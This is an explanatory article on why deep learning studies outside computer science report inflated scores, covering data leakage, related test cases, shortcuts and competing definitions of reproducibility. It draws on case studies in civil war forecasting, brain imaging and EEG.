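# Deep learning outside computer science: why applied studies go wrong, the recurring errors, and the standards meant to prevent them

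## What a model's test score is meant to show

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that fits large neural networks to data. Computer scientists developed it for tasks such as recognising images and speech. Researchers in medicine, ecology, chemistry and other fields now use it to predict diagnoses, species ranges or the properties of molecules. Most of them are domain researchers, trained in the field they study and not in machine learning. Their papers typically report a score for how well a model performed on new cases, then use that score to draw a conclusion about the world. Reviewers in many fields have found published scores that were too high, sometimes because of mistakes that readers could not have detected from the paper. To understand these mistakes, readers need to know how a score is produced and what must be true for it to hold outside the data set.

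### From scans to a score

Suppose a hospital has scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain disease, and a team wants a network that takes a scan and returns the probability that the patient has the disease. The network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called parameters. It works in layers. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the pixels' brightness values and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to those results, and so on until the last layer produces a single number between 0 and 1. A "deep" network is one with many layers.

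The parameters start random. A training program runs a batch of scans through the network and computes a loss $L$, which measures how far the outputs are from the known diagnoses. It then changes each parameter $w$ slightly in the direction that would lower the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After thousands of steps, the outputs usually match the diagnoses well.

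That match is weak evidence, because a network with millions of parameters and only 1,000 scans can fit chance features of these particular patients, a failure known as overfitting. Lones (2021) writes in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* that a complex enough model "can entirely learn a training set yet capture no generalisable knowledge". Statisticians used to regard fitting so many parameters as hopeless, yet deep networks with far more parameters than data points often predict very well, as Scorzato (2024) points out in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*. Counting parameters therefore does not show whether a given network has overfitted. The practical check is to test it on held-out data, which are cases not used in the fitting.

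The team might therefore divide its patients into a training set of 600, a validation set of 200 and a test set of 200. It fits the parameters on the training set. It uses the validation set to choose between versions of the network that differ in number of layers, step size and when training stops. Because the team keeps whichever version did best on the validation patients, that version's validation score is inflated, partly by luck. The test set is for measuring the final version once. Lones warns that if the team goes back to the test set repeatedly and adjusts the network each time, the test set becomes an implicit part of training.

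When data are scarce, many researchers use cross-validation instead. The team would split the 1,000 patients into ten groups of 100, fit a network on nine groups, test it on the tenth, and repeat with a new network until each group has been used once for testing. The average of the ten scores describes the procedure for building networks, not any one of the ten networks. Quoting the best network's score would be a mistake, since that network may simply have been tested on the easiest group.

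A test score also depends on the measure used. Accuracy is the share of cases the model classifies correctly. If 20 of the 200 test patients are ill, a program that calls everybody healthy has an accuracy of 90% but identifies none of the ill patients. Medical papers more often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random ill patient a higher output than a random healthy one. The test set contains 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs. If the model gives the ill patient the higher output in 3,060 of them, its AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

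### Four uses for the same number

The value of an AUC of 0.85 depends on what the team wants to use it for. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) use the term "machine-learning-based science" for research that makes a scientific claim with a model's performance as the evidence. Here, the team might claim that scans hold enough information to detect the disease in new patients. Sometimes the performance is practically the whole finding. In the Fragile Families Challenge, sociologists asked many teams to predict children's life outcomes from the same data to learn how predictable those outcomes are.

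Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish this from several other activities that produce similar numbers. One is methods research, in which a computer scientist proposes a new algorithm and shows that it beats older ones on a standard data set. The claim is about the algorithm, and it can hold even if the data set doesn't represent any real population well.

Engineers building a product need less from the score. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) observe in *REFORMS* that a social media company predicting clicks on advertisements mostly wants to know which of several models is best. A rough estimate is enough because the company can release the model to a few users and soon see whether its predictions come true.

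In prediction contests, an independent organiser prepares the data, keeps the test set secret and does the scoring, so a contestant cannot contaminate the test by accident.

A team doing science usually has none of these protections. It holds the whole data set while building the model, and no market or organiser will correct its score afterwards. It also cares about the absolute value of the score and about small differences between models, which engineers can often ignore. Scientific work escapes the problem when a model only proposes candidates, such as new drugs, and a laboratory then checks each one. The laboratory result is then the evidence, and a poor model mainly wastes time. Scorzato describes this as using machine learning for discovery and not for justification.

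### Seven assumptions

Suppose the team reports its AUC of 0.85 and concludes that the disease can be detected from scans this well. That inference depends on seven assumptions.

1. Nothing from the test data, and nothing unavailable at prediction time, went into building the model. A team breaks this if it uses all 1,000 patients to decide which image features to keep, or if it gives the network a list of drugs that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis. The usual name for the error is leakage.
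2. Test cases are independent of training cases at the level of the claim. If each patient has three scans and the team divides up scans instead of patients, the same people appear on both sides. That is fine for a claim about further scans of known patients, but not for a claim about new patients.
3. The model's success comes from the phenomenon and not from a by-product of how the data were collected. If nurses scanned the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network can score well by detecting the machine. Such a feature is a shortcut.
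4. The model's inductive bias suits the data. Inductive bias means the built-in preferences of a model and its training procedure for some patterns over others. Many image networks, for example, favour patterns among neighbouring pixels, which makes sense for a scan and much less sense for a spreadsheet whose columns could stand in any order.
5. The comparison methods were strong. If the paper also claims that the task needs deep learning, then a simpler method, or baseline, has to do worse on the same patients after equally careful tuning. A logistic regression on age and blood pressure might be enough to embarrass the network.
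6. The metric and the sample size support the claim. In one civil-war forecasting study with only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the reported AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.
7. The test population is the population of the claim. All 200 test patients came from one hospital, so the score is evidence about that hospital's patients, and about patients elsewhere only to the extent that they and their scans are alike.

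Leakage, related cases and shortcuts tend to make the phenomenon look more predictable than it is. A badly matched inductive bias usually makes it look less predictable, so a low score is poor evidence that nothing in the scans predicts the disease. A weak baseline doesn't change the network's own score; it undermines only the claim that the network outperforms other methods.

Carefully splitting patients at random does not prevent most of these problems. The portable machine and the single hospital appear in both the training and test sets, so the test score will look excellent. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue that a clean split and a test score are not enough to support a scientific claim. They want researchers to argue explicitly that the test set stayed separate, that every input to the model is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about. They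 report that most papers make none of these arguments in full. In *REFORMS*, a later set of reporting standards, Kapoor and colleagues also ask researchers to justify their choice of model, baselines and metric, and to report uncertainty.

No study should be expected to satisfy the whole list perfectly. Scorzato argues that every estimate of a model's error rests on assumptions, because infinitely many models fit any given data and make different predictions about the next case. Even the separation of test data is a matter of degree. Strict separation would rule out testing a new network on any data set that appeared in a paper its designers had read, since the paper may have influenced their choices, and hardly anyone could work that way. Readers can reasonably ask which assumptions a study depends on most and whether its authors checked them.

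### Same numbers, wrong result

A study can break several of these assumptions and still give identical results every time somebody runs it. Computational reproducibility means that an independent researcher who has the original code and data gets the numbers in the paper. This can be difficult, and Kapoor and colleagues report that two editors of a journal issue on the Fragile Families Challenge spent 13 months trying to rerun 12 papers and succeeded with 7. Neural networks are harder to reproduce because their training involves chance. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an experiment in which 16 training runs of one small network, with the same settings, ended at accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%.

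But a successful rerun shows only that the code produces the reported numbers. Kapoor and Narayanan examined four papers from leading political science journals which found that complex models forecast civil war better than logistic regression. According to Jessica Hullman's *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), they could reproduce the ranking of the models in all four papers, but also found leakage in all four. Correcting the leakage eliminated the complex models' advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

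Kapoor and Narayanan call such findings irreproducible. They count a finding as reproducible only if its code and data are available and the analysis is correct. In the 2022 preprint of their study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, they argue that the narrower definition, which does not require a correct analysis, would let a paper with an outright bug in its code count as reproducible. They concede that researchers have not agreed on what the term means.

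Researchers do not agree on what "reproducible" means. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 papers and found the word used for eight different concerns. They use it only for a different team getting the same results from the original code and data, and note that a result can be reproducible in this sense and still be meaningless. Desai and colleagues also require the second team to check that the first carried out its design correctly. They treat the quality of the design as a separate question, so a study with data leakage in its design could pass if it followed that design faithfully. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) follows the US National Academies in using "replicability" to mean getting consistent results from new data, although some researchers swap the meanings of the two words.

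The wider definition of "irreproducible" emphasizes errors that matter, but it is confusing because most readers will think the word means that rerunning the analysis gave different numbers. "Invalid" is a plainer word for a result that can be reproduced exactly but rests on a faulty test. An invalid result does not make the underlying claim false. Kapoor and Narayanan say on their Princeton University project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, that a failure may mean only that the evidence falls short, or that the claim holds in narrower circumstances.

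### What regression teaches, and what it leaves out

Many domain researchers come to neural networks from regression and keep its habits. The two methods are similar on paper, and a commenter under Hullman's post calls a neural network "nothing more than a structured non-linear regression". But people use the fitted models differently, which Kapoor and colleagues explain through the statistician Leo Breiman's "two cultures". A researcher in the first culture asks how household income relates to the likelihood of depression, fits a logistic regression, and interprets the coefficient on income. A researcher in the second asks how accurately anything in the data can predict depression, and is less concerned with the form of the model. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues write in *Worst of both worlds* that researchers often assume a model that explains well must also predict well.

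Courses in classical linear regression teach students to check that the relationship is roughly linear, that the errors are independent and have a constant spread, that no two predictors are nearly identical, and that a few unusual cases are not driving the result. These checks guard against misleading coefficients and standard errors, and a student can do most of them by plotting the data used for fitting. None of those plots would show that a team had included the test patients when selecting features, or that the sickest patients were scanned on a separate machine, because finding these problems requires knowing how the data were collected and handled.

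Some of the training carries over in altered form. Treating three scans from one patient as if they came from three patients typically makes a regression's standard errors too small. The same mistake in a test set can make the score itself too high. Regression software reports standard errors by default, but the margin of error for an AUC usually has to be computed separately. Of the 12 civil-war papers whose code Kapoor and Narayanan examined, 9 gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

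A step that is routine when explaining past events can be an error when predicting. For example, researchers often have to impute, or fill in, missing values. If they want to explain past events, they can impute the whole dataset at once. If they want to predict, imputation is part of the model and must use only the training set. One of the four civil-war papers imputed its training and test data together, and used information about which test cases were wars to do so. More than 95% of the test values were missing, so the models' predictions were based mostly on values imputed with knowledge of the outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan found that when the imputation was done correctly, the paper's favoured model did no better than logistic regression.

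## Leakage: test information used in building the model

Leakage occurs when researchers build a model with information that they would not have when applying it to new cases. The hospital team can check for it by imagining that somebody had locked away the records of the 200 test patients before the work began, and had deleted from every record anything that a doctor would learn only after the moment of prediction. If any step would then have had to change, from cleaning the data to deciding when to stop training, the test score describes a situation that will never arise with a new patient, and it is usually too high.

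Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly, as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. On this definition, a study can have leakage even if it keeps its test data separate, because the test cases may not represent the cases the claim is about. Earlier writers did not count a biased choice of test cases as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan do, because it has the same cause (a spurious correlation) and the same effect (an inflated score) as other leakage. They sort leakage into eight types in three groups, and the cases below all come from the studies and reviews they collected.

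| Head | Type | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not separate | No test set | None of the 15 papers in a review of family-relations research had separate test data |
| | Joint preprocessing | Political scientists filled in missing values in training and test data together |
| | Joint feature selection | 23 of 41 genomics papers in one review chose their features using the test data |
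| | Duplicates | A toxicology study had the same records in its training and test sets |
| Illegitimate features | Illegitimate features | A model used blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Test set not from the population of the claim | Temporal leakage | 11 of 58 software-engineering papers in one review let models learn from data later than the test data |
| | Related cases | A study of tissue images had images of the same patient on both sides of the split |
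| | Sampling bias | An autism study left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose |

Testing on the training data is the crudest of these errors, but it is an easy one for people trained in regression to make, because they routinely report how well a model fits the data used to fit it. This does little harm with few predictors. If $p$ predictors are pure noise, a linear regression on $n$ cases still "explains" about $p/(n-1)$ of the variance. With 1,000 patients, that is about 0.5% for 5 predictors and 50% for 500. A network with millions of parameters can fit the noise completely.

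### A near-perfect score from pure noise

Joint feature selection, which uses the training and test samples together, is harder to spot because the researcher does cross-validate. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009), a standard textbook, warns against it, and a set of lecture slides, *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* (undated), gives the usual demonstration. The data are 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 features that are random numbers unrelated to the classes, so no model can do better than a 50% error rate on new samples. A researcher picks the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 samples, then cross-validates a classifier that uses only those features. The slides give the resulting error estimate as zero.

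A rough calculation shows where the zero comes from. In 50 samples, the correlation between a random feature and the class has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{49} \approx 0.14$. The strongest 100 of 5,000 features, the top 2%, have correlations that average about 0.38 in absolute value by chance alone.

Code the two classes as +1 and −1, scale each feature to a standard deviation of 1, and flip the sign of any feature with a negative correlation. Each chosen feature then leans towards a sample's true class by 0.38 on average. Adding up the 100 features gives

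$$\text{average lean} = 100 \times 0.38 = 38, \qquad \text{spread} = \sqrt{100 \times (1 - 0.38^2)} \approx 9.$$

The sum points to the wrong class only when a sample falls about four standard deviations below average, which almost never happens. This is true of all 50 samples, including the five held out at each step of ten-fold cross-validation, because the features were chosen using those five too.

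The fix is to select the features inside the cross-validation. The researcher sets five samples aside, ranks all 5,000 features on the other 45, keeps the best 100, fits the classifier and only then tests it on the five. The chosen features still correlate strongly with the correct class among the 45, but not among the five, so the sum averages zero there and the classifier is right half the time. Each fold will pick a different 100 features, which is fine because cross-validation measures the whole procedure, including selection.

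Researchers can check their own work for leakage by shuffling the labels at random and rerunning everything from the raw data. A score clearly above chance means that test information has leaked into the model. The check misses some kinds of leakage, though. If a model predicts a diagnosis from a drug that doctors prescribe after it, the check won't reveal the problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between the drug and the label.

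How much the error distorts results on real data depends on how much signal the data contain. The slides include a reanalysis of a breast cancer study that van 't Veer and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2002. From 4,918 genes measured in 78 patients, they chose the 70 that correlated best with the outcome in all 78. In a regression on the same patients that included clinical measures such as age and tumour size, the resulting gene score had a coefficient of 4.1, 3.8 standard errors from zero. The reanalysis scored each group of six patients using genes chosen on the other 72, and the coefficient fell to 1.5, or 2.3 standard errors from zero. The genes did carry information about the outcome, but much less than the original analysis suggested.

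Other findings disappear entirely once the leak is removed. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) describes a prominent 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. When other researchers removed the leak from its feature selection, they found no predictive power. The paper, since retracted, had gathered 254 citations. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that the same leak can arise less obviously, when a researcher uses the whole dataset to test which brain networks differ between two groups and then builds a predictive model from those networks. The first step would be good practice in an explanatory study.

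Hastie and colleagues allow one exception to their rule, which is that a researcher may screen features before splitting the data if the screening ignores the labels, for instance by keeping the 1,000 features that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that this is always safe. The disagreement matters because much routine preprocessing, such as rescaling, ignores the labels.

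### Copies on both sides of the split

If a test case is also in the training data, the model can reproduce the memorized answer instead of predicting it. Some of these duplicates are already in the raw data, often because someone merged overlapping public collections, and researchers create others.

This happens most often when one class is rare. The hospital has 100 ill patients and 900 healthy ones, and a network trained on them may achieve a low loss while mostly ignoring the ill patients. A common remedy is oversampling, or copying the rare cases until the classes balance. Including each ill patient nine times gives 900 ill rows, as many as the healthy ones. Oversampling the training set alone is fine. But suppose the team oversamples before splitting the rows, then sends 60% to training. Each ill row in the test set has eight other copies, and the chance that none of them landed in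 the training set is $0.4^8$, or less than 0.1%. Almost every ill patient in the test set is therefore also in the training set, while the healthy ones are new. A network that memorised its training data and learned nothing about the disease could get an excellent AUC.

Many researchers use a refinement called SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared the two methods on 777 datasets with unbalanced classes and found that they inflated scores by practically the same amount, even though SMOTE does not make exact copies of rows.

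### Features that give away the answer

An illegitimate feature is one that the model should not have for its task. In the blood-pressure case, a model learned to predict hypertension from data that included whether the patient took drugs to treat it. Nobody would have that information yet for a new patient. A doctor who already knew that the patient was taking the drugs would not need a prediction.

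No split of the data can prevent this, because the feature is just as informative in the test set as in the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this kind of leakage into sub-types, because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject. This gives domain researchers an advantage over computer scientists. A cardiologist who looks through the columns will see at once what is wrong with the drug column, but somebody has to check them all, because one bad column among hundreds is enough to spoil the result.

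In a more extreme form of leakage, the label can be computed directly from the inputs. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) audited a deep-learning pipeline that detected autism from brain scans and screening questionnaires. The pipeline's reported balanced accuracy was 0.999. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of autistic people and the share of others that the model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.) Each questionnaire has ten items, and the network had learned to add up their scores, because the label was "autism" exactly when the total was four or more in all 1,054 records of the toddler version, and seven or more in all 704 records of the adult version.

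Without the questionnaires, balanced accuracy dropped to 0.637. The auditors then fixed two more faults together, which lowered it to 0.557. The developers had kept whichever version of the network did best on the test site, and some of the "model outputs" were random numbers generated from the true diagnoses. After the remaining repairs and a switch to the best-performing valid system, balanced accuracy was 0.632. The size of each drop depends on the order of the repairs, because other leaks cannot raise a score that the questionnaires have already made perfect. This is only one pipeline, but it shows that a high score can hide several faults, which in this case were found by reading the code.

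### The civil war papers

The most thorough correction of leakage in a single field is Kapoor and Narayanan's study of civil war prediction. After the leakage was corrected, complex models, including random forests (which average many decision trees), lost nearly all of their reported advantage over logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a literature search and narrowed them to the 12 that predicted civil war, tested on separate data, and shared complete code and data. The four papers with leakage were the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models.

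Muchlinski and colleagues imputed their training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, reused a dataset with values already imputed, so they inherited the leak. Kaufman and colleagues included proxies for the outcome, which are illegitimate features because they largely restate whether a war occurred.

After correction, the complex models kept a lead only in Wang's paper, by 0.01 in AUC. The comparison, if anything, favored the complex models, because political scientists had designed the logistic regressions to explain past wars and had not tuned them for prediction. Leakage had raised the scores of the logistic regressions too, but it raised those of the complex models more, because a flexible model can exploit a spurious pattern that a simple one cannot represent. Leakage can therefore produce a false ranking of models even when it is available to every model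 in the comparison.

None of these errors was visible in the published text. Kapoor and Narayanan needed the code and data to find them.

### How much each type inflates a score

The civil war papers show that joint preprocessing can produce an entire finding, but they don't show that it usually does. Until recently, nobody had compared the types of leakage on a large and varied collection of data. Roth set out to do this with 29 experiments on 2,047 datasets.

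All the datasets are tables with a yes-or-no outcome. The median one has about 1,900 rows and 18 features. For each, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation correctly, ran it again with one deliberate error, and recorded the difference in AUC. Most experiments used logistic regression and random forests.

Leakage from preprocessing that ignores the labels hardly mattered. Rescaling features on the full dataset changed the average AUC by 0.000, and no preprocessing error of this kind raised it by as much as 0.005. Chaining three of them lowered it by 0.007. The hospital example shows why. Suppose the team subtracts each feature's mean, computed from all 1,000 patients instead of the 800 outside the test set. The two means will typically differ by about 1.6% of a standard deviation, and the shift is the same for ill and healthy patients, so it gives the model almost no information about who is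 ill.

Choosing between models by their test scores had a much larger effect. Picking the best of ten candidates this way increased AUC by 0.040 on average, and increased it in 92% of the datasets. Using test data to decide when to stop training added 0.008. Neither practice is listed separately among Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage, although both violate their general requirement that test data play no part in modelling.

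Researchers can also select results by random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Reporting the best of ten seeds added 0.045 in one of Roth's experiments but only 0.016 for random forests in another, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The effect was zero for logistic regression, which involves no chance.

When 10% of the test rows also appeared in the training data, the duplicates inflated scores least for models too simple to memorise individual cases and most for unrestricted decision trees. At 30% duplication, the inflation exceeded 0.07 in the worst case.

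Most of these effects shrink as datasets grow. Roth measured them at different sample sizes by taking random subsets of the larger datasets:

| Rows | Rescaling on all data | Choosing a model on test data | Best of ten seeds | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.005 | +0.115 | +0.137 | +0.247 |
| 500 | 0.000 | +0.049 | +0.060 | +0.109 |
| 2,000 | +0.001 | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | not measured |

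With 50 rows, oversampling added a quarter of a point of AUC, enough to turn a useless model with an AUC of 0.5 into a respectable one at 0.75. (Roth's account of this experiment is inconsistent. The results describe oversampling before the split, while the introduction says that the copies stay on one side of it. An effect this large makes more sense if copies crossed over.)

Much of the effect that remains at 10,000 rows in the column for choosing a model on test data is not inflation. Roth compared the best of several models with one picked at random, and the best model may really be better. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at typical dataset sizes and about 10% at 10,000 rows. Roth uses the seed effect to measure pure luck, so the uncertainty about seeds also applies to this estimate. If the lower seed figure is closer to the truth, luck's share at typical sizes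 is well under 90%.

### How far the ranking carries over

Roth tested no neural networks, images or text. The datasets are mostly tidy academic benchmarks, and Roth introduced the errors deliberately, so their effects may differ from those of accidental errors. Roth also develops a software package meant to prevent leakage. The raw results had not yet been released. However, Roth set aside half of the datasets to check effects found in the other half, and the main effects closely matched.

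Duplicates would probably be a bigger problem for neural networks. Roth expects this, as do Rosenblatt and colleagues, because networks can memorise individual cases, but none of them tested it. Training a network also offers more opportunities for selection than fitting a logistic regression, because it involves chance and many more settings.

Two years earlier, Rosenblatt and colleagues had made a similar comparison on data of a very different shape. They used brain scans from four studies of children and young people to predict age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test. Their inputs were the strengths of the connections between 268 brain regions, or 35,778 features per person, and one of the studies had only about 400 to 600 people. They measured success by the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual values, where zero means no predictive power.

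In that study, choosing features on the full dataset raised $r$ for attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48. The scans did not predict attention problems, so the leak alone produced what many researchers would publish as a solid result. For the reasoning test, $r$ rose by 0.17, from 0.30 without leakage. For age, which the scans predicted very well ($r$ = 0.80), it rose by only 0.03. Including 20% of the participants twice followed a similar pattern, adding 0.28 for attention problems, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.04 for age. Leakage is therefore most dangerous when the real signal is weak, because it can inflate the result more.

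The results for label-blind preprocessing also agree with Roth's. Correcting for differences between scanning sites on the full dataset changed $r$ by 0.01 at most. Ubaida and colleagues found that a similar correction raised the AUC of some of their models by 0.02 to 0.03 but did not improve their graph network. One leak made results look worse. When Rosenblatt and colleagues removed the influence of background variables from the training and test data together, $r$ for the reasoning test fell by 0.09. Leakage can therefore hide a real effect, although this is much less common.

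The two comparisons seem to conflict on feature selection mostly because their datasets have different numbers of features. Roth found almost no inflation on ordinary tables with fewer features than rows, an average of 0.001 in AUC. The figure rose to 0.018 in datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, and reached 0.10 in some datasets with about as many features as rows. The noise demonstration has 100 features per row, and the smallest of the four brain studies had at least 59. With that many features, some will match the labels by chance in any sample. The largest brain study, with nearly 8,000 children, was the least affected.

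### When the standard warning matters

On Roth's evidence, rescaling data before splitting it is the least harmful kind of leakage, at least in tables with many more rows than features, though textbooks and courses constantly warn against it. In a paper with 2,000 patients and 18 measurements, it is a real mistake but probably not a reason to doubt the conclusion. A reviewer would learn more by asking how many models the researchers tried and which data they used to choose between them.

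The same warning applies in full under other conditions, most clearly when preprocessing uses the labels. Roth tested target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a patient's postcode, with the average outcome in that category. Doing this on the full dataset added 0.021 to AUC, far more than any step that ignored the labels, because each test patient's own outcome goes into the average. The warning also applies to feature selection and to the imputation in the civil war paper, which used the outcomes of test cases.

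Missing data is a further reason for caution, because Roth's experiments covered rescaling, encoding and several other steps, but not imputation. Filling in a few gaps using the full dataset may well be as harmless as rescaling it. But when more than 95% of the test values are missing, as in that civil war paper, imputation supplies most of the model's test inputs.

The effects of leakage are less predictable in small samples. When Rosenblatt and colleagues cut their datasets to 100 people, leaks that had no effect on average sometimes changed $r$ by 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction. Many domain researchers work with a few dozen patients, thousands of genes or brain connections, and a weak signal, so they can take little reassurance from the benchmark averages. Fitting every step inside the fold takes little extra work, since scikit-learn, the software library that Roth used, has a Pipeline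 tool that does it automatically. The tool covers only the steps that a researcher puts into it, so a list of genes chosen beforehand on the full dataset will still leak test information.

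## Test cases that are related to the training cases

A team can keep its test set out of every modelling step and still get an inflated score, because some test cases may closely resemble training cases. A random split gives a fair test only if the cases are independent, meaning that knowing the inputs and label of one case does not change the probabilities for another ($p(x_i, y_i \mid x_j, y_j) = p(x_i, y_i)$). Cases in scientific data are often related. Hospitals scan the same patient several times, sensors take readings a second apart, forest plots lie next to each other, and proteins of one family have similar structures because they share an ancestor.

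### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

Suppose a team has three scans from each of 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and the disease leaves no trace on a scan. Skulls differ in shape, so a network can still match two scans of the same person. The team splits the 600 scans at random and trains on 60% of them. For each test scan, the chance that the training set contains at least one of the same patient's other two scans is $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. A network that has memorised the training scans can copy the right diagnosis in those cases and guess in the rest, for an accuracy of $0.84 + 0.16/2 = 92\%$. Its accuracy on new patients would be 50%.

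In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) took brain scans of 200 people from a public collection and gave each person a diagnosis at random. Each scan is a three-dimensional volume, which researchers often cut into two-dimensional slices to get more training images. When the team divided the slices at random between training and test sets, three networks predicted the assigned diagnosis correctly for 94% to 96% of the test slices. When it kept all of each person's slices in the same set, accuracy was 49% to 53%.

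This experiment also shows that when a dataset has several images of each person, the label-shuffling check for leakage has to give one random label to each person, not to each image. If labels vary between images of the same person, recognising the person no longer helps the network predict the label, and the check misses the leakage.

### Several records from one person

Yagis and colleagues also tested their networks with the true diagnoses, for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, made a similar comparison with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They retrained two published networks without changing their design. One was trained to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people with memory complaints but no measurable impairment.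 Cutting five minutes of recording into two-second segments gives about 150 segments per person, so under a random split almost every test segment has more than a hundred segments from the same person in the training set. The other network was trained to detect epileptic seizures in recordings from 14 patients.

| Study | Task | Accuracy, records split at random | Accuracy, each person kept on one side |
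|---|---|---|---|
| Yagis and colleagues | Alzheimer's, 200 people | 94–99% | 66–69% |
| Yagis and colleagues | Alzheimer's, 34 people | 99% | 54–57% |
| Yagis and colleagues | Parkinson's, 200 people | 94–96% | 47–48% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's, 98 people | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Seizures, 14 people | 79.1% | 65.1% |

Guessing gives about 50% in every row, so the networks in the Parkinson's and EEG Alzheimer's tasks had learned nothing that helped with new people. The gap is smaller for seizures because every patient has both seizure and normal segments, so recognising the patient does not reveal the label. Yagis and colleagues warn that their networks overfitted badly, and that better training might have raised the scores on new people and narrowed the gap.

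Brookshire and colleagues then looked at 63 published papers that used deep learning on EEG to detect disorders. Only 17 clearly put each person's data in only the training set or only the test set. Some of the other 46 trained a separate model for each patient, which is legitimate if the claim is only about that patient.

In Alzheimer's research, studies at higher risk of this error tend to report higher accuracy. Young, Gates and colleagues reviewed 44 studies in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025). The 27 studies that confirmed splitting by person reported accuracies of 66% to 90%, the 11 with unclear descriptions reported 85% to 96%, and the 6 at high risk of leakage reported 95% to 99%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments above because the studies differed in their data and tasks, and the high-risk group also included studies with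 no held-out data. In the review, the share of studies using high-risk methods fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier figure is based on only three studies, two of which were high-risk.

Random splitting may not explain all of the near-perfect results. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a failed attempt to replicate a network with reported accuracies of up to 99.99%. Splitting by slice instead of by person raised the replicators' accuracy considerably, but only to a median of 84%.

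The same mistake occurs outside medicine. In 2021 Liu and Szirányi reported over 99% accuracy for a system that lets a rescue drone read people's gestures. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, points out that the data came from only six people and the test set was a random 10% of it. Each person accounts for about 17% of the data on average, so the test set almost certainly contains frames from people who are also in the training set. A rescue drone has to understand strangers' gestures, which this test does not measure. Varga did not rerun the system, so it is not known how far its accuracy would fall on new people. Varga's other evidence is less convincing. It includes three chatbots' opinions of the published training curves, and the observation that test accuracy was slightly above training accuracy, which can also happen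 in a sound study.

### Decoding the time instead of the picture

Recordings of one person made close together in time resemble each other, even when the person is doing different things. This led to a long dispute over a 2017 study by Spampinato and colleagues. They showed six people 2,000 pictures from 40 classes, such as pandas, and trained a network to name the class from half a second of EEG. Its accuracy was 83%, against 2.5% for guessing. All 50 pictures of a class appeared in one 25-second block, and the split put pictures from every block in both the training and test sets. The network could therefore succeed by detecting when the EEG was recorded.

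Li, Johansen and colleagues argued in *Training on the test set?* (2018) that a study classifying EEG recordings by the picture a person was viewing had, in effect, trained on its test data. A journal published their work in 2021 as *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. They found that a single millisecond of signal from a random moment was enough for about 93% accuracy on the original data, which makes it unlikely that the network was following the brain's response to a picture. Testing on people left out of training lowered accuracy to about chance, although that alone proves little, because brains differ. Accuracy was also at chance on new data they recorded from one person with the classes shuffled together. When they gave each block of shuffled pictures an arbitrary label, classifiers could predict the labels almost perfectly.

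Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) replied for the original team in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*. They conceded that slow drift in the signal had inflated the 83%, and reported about 50% after filtering out the drift. They also tested the network on the blank screens between blocks. If it were detecting time, it should have assigned these to the block before or after, but it did so only slightly more often than chance. They argued that Li and colleagues had tired their subject with a 23-minute session without reported breaks, which left little in the signal except drift.

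The blank-screen result is a serious counterargument. The 50% result is less persuasive, because the filtered test segments still came from the same blocks as the training segments, and Li and colleagues could predict arbitrary block labels well above chance in filtered data too. When Palazzo and colleagues ran their own version with shuffled classes, accuracy was at chance, which they attribute to the shuffled design weakening the brain's response. Even so, neither group could decode the 40 classes from its recordings when class was not tied to time.

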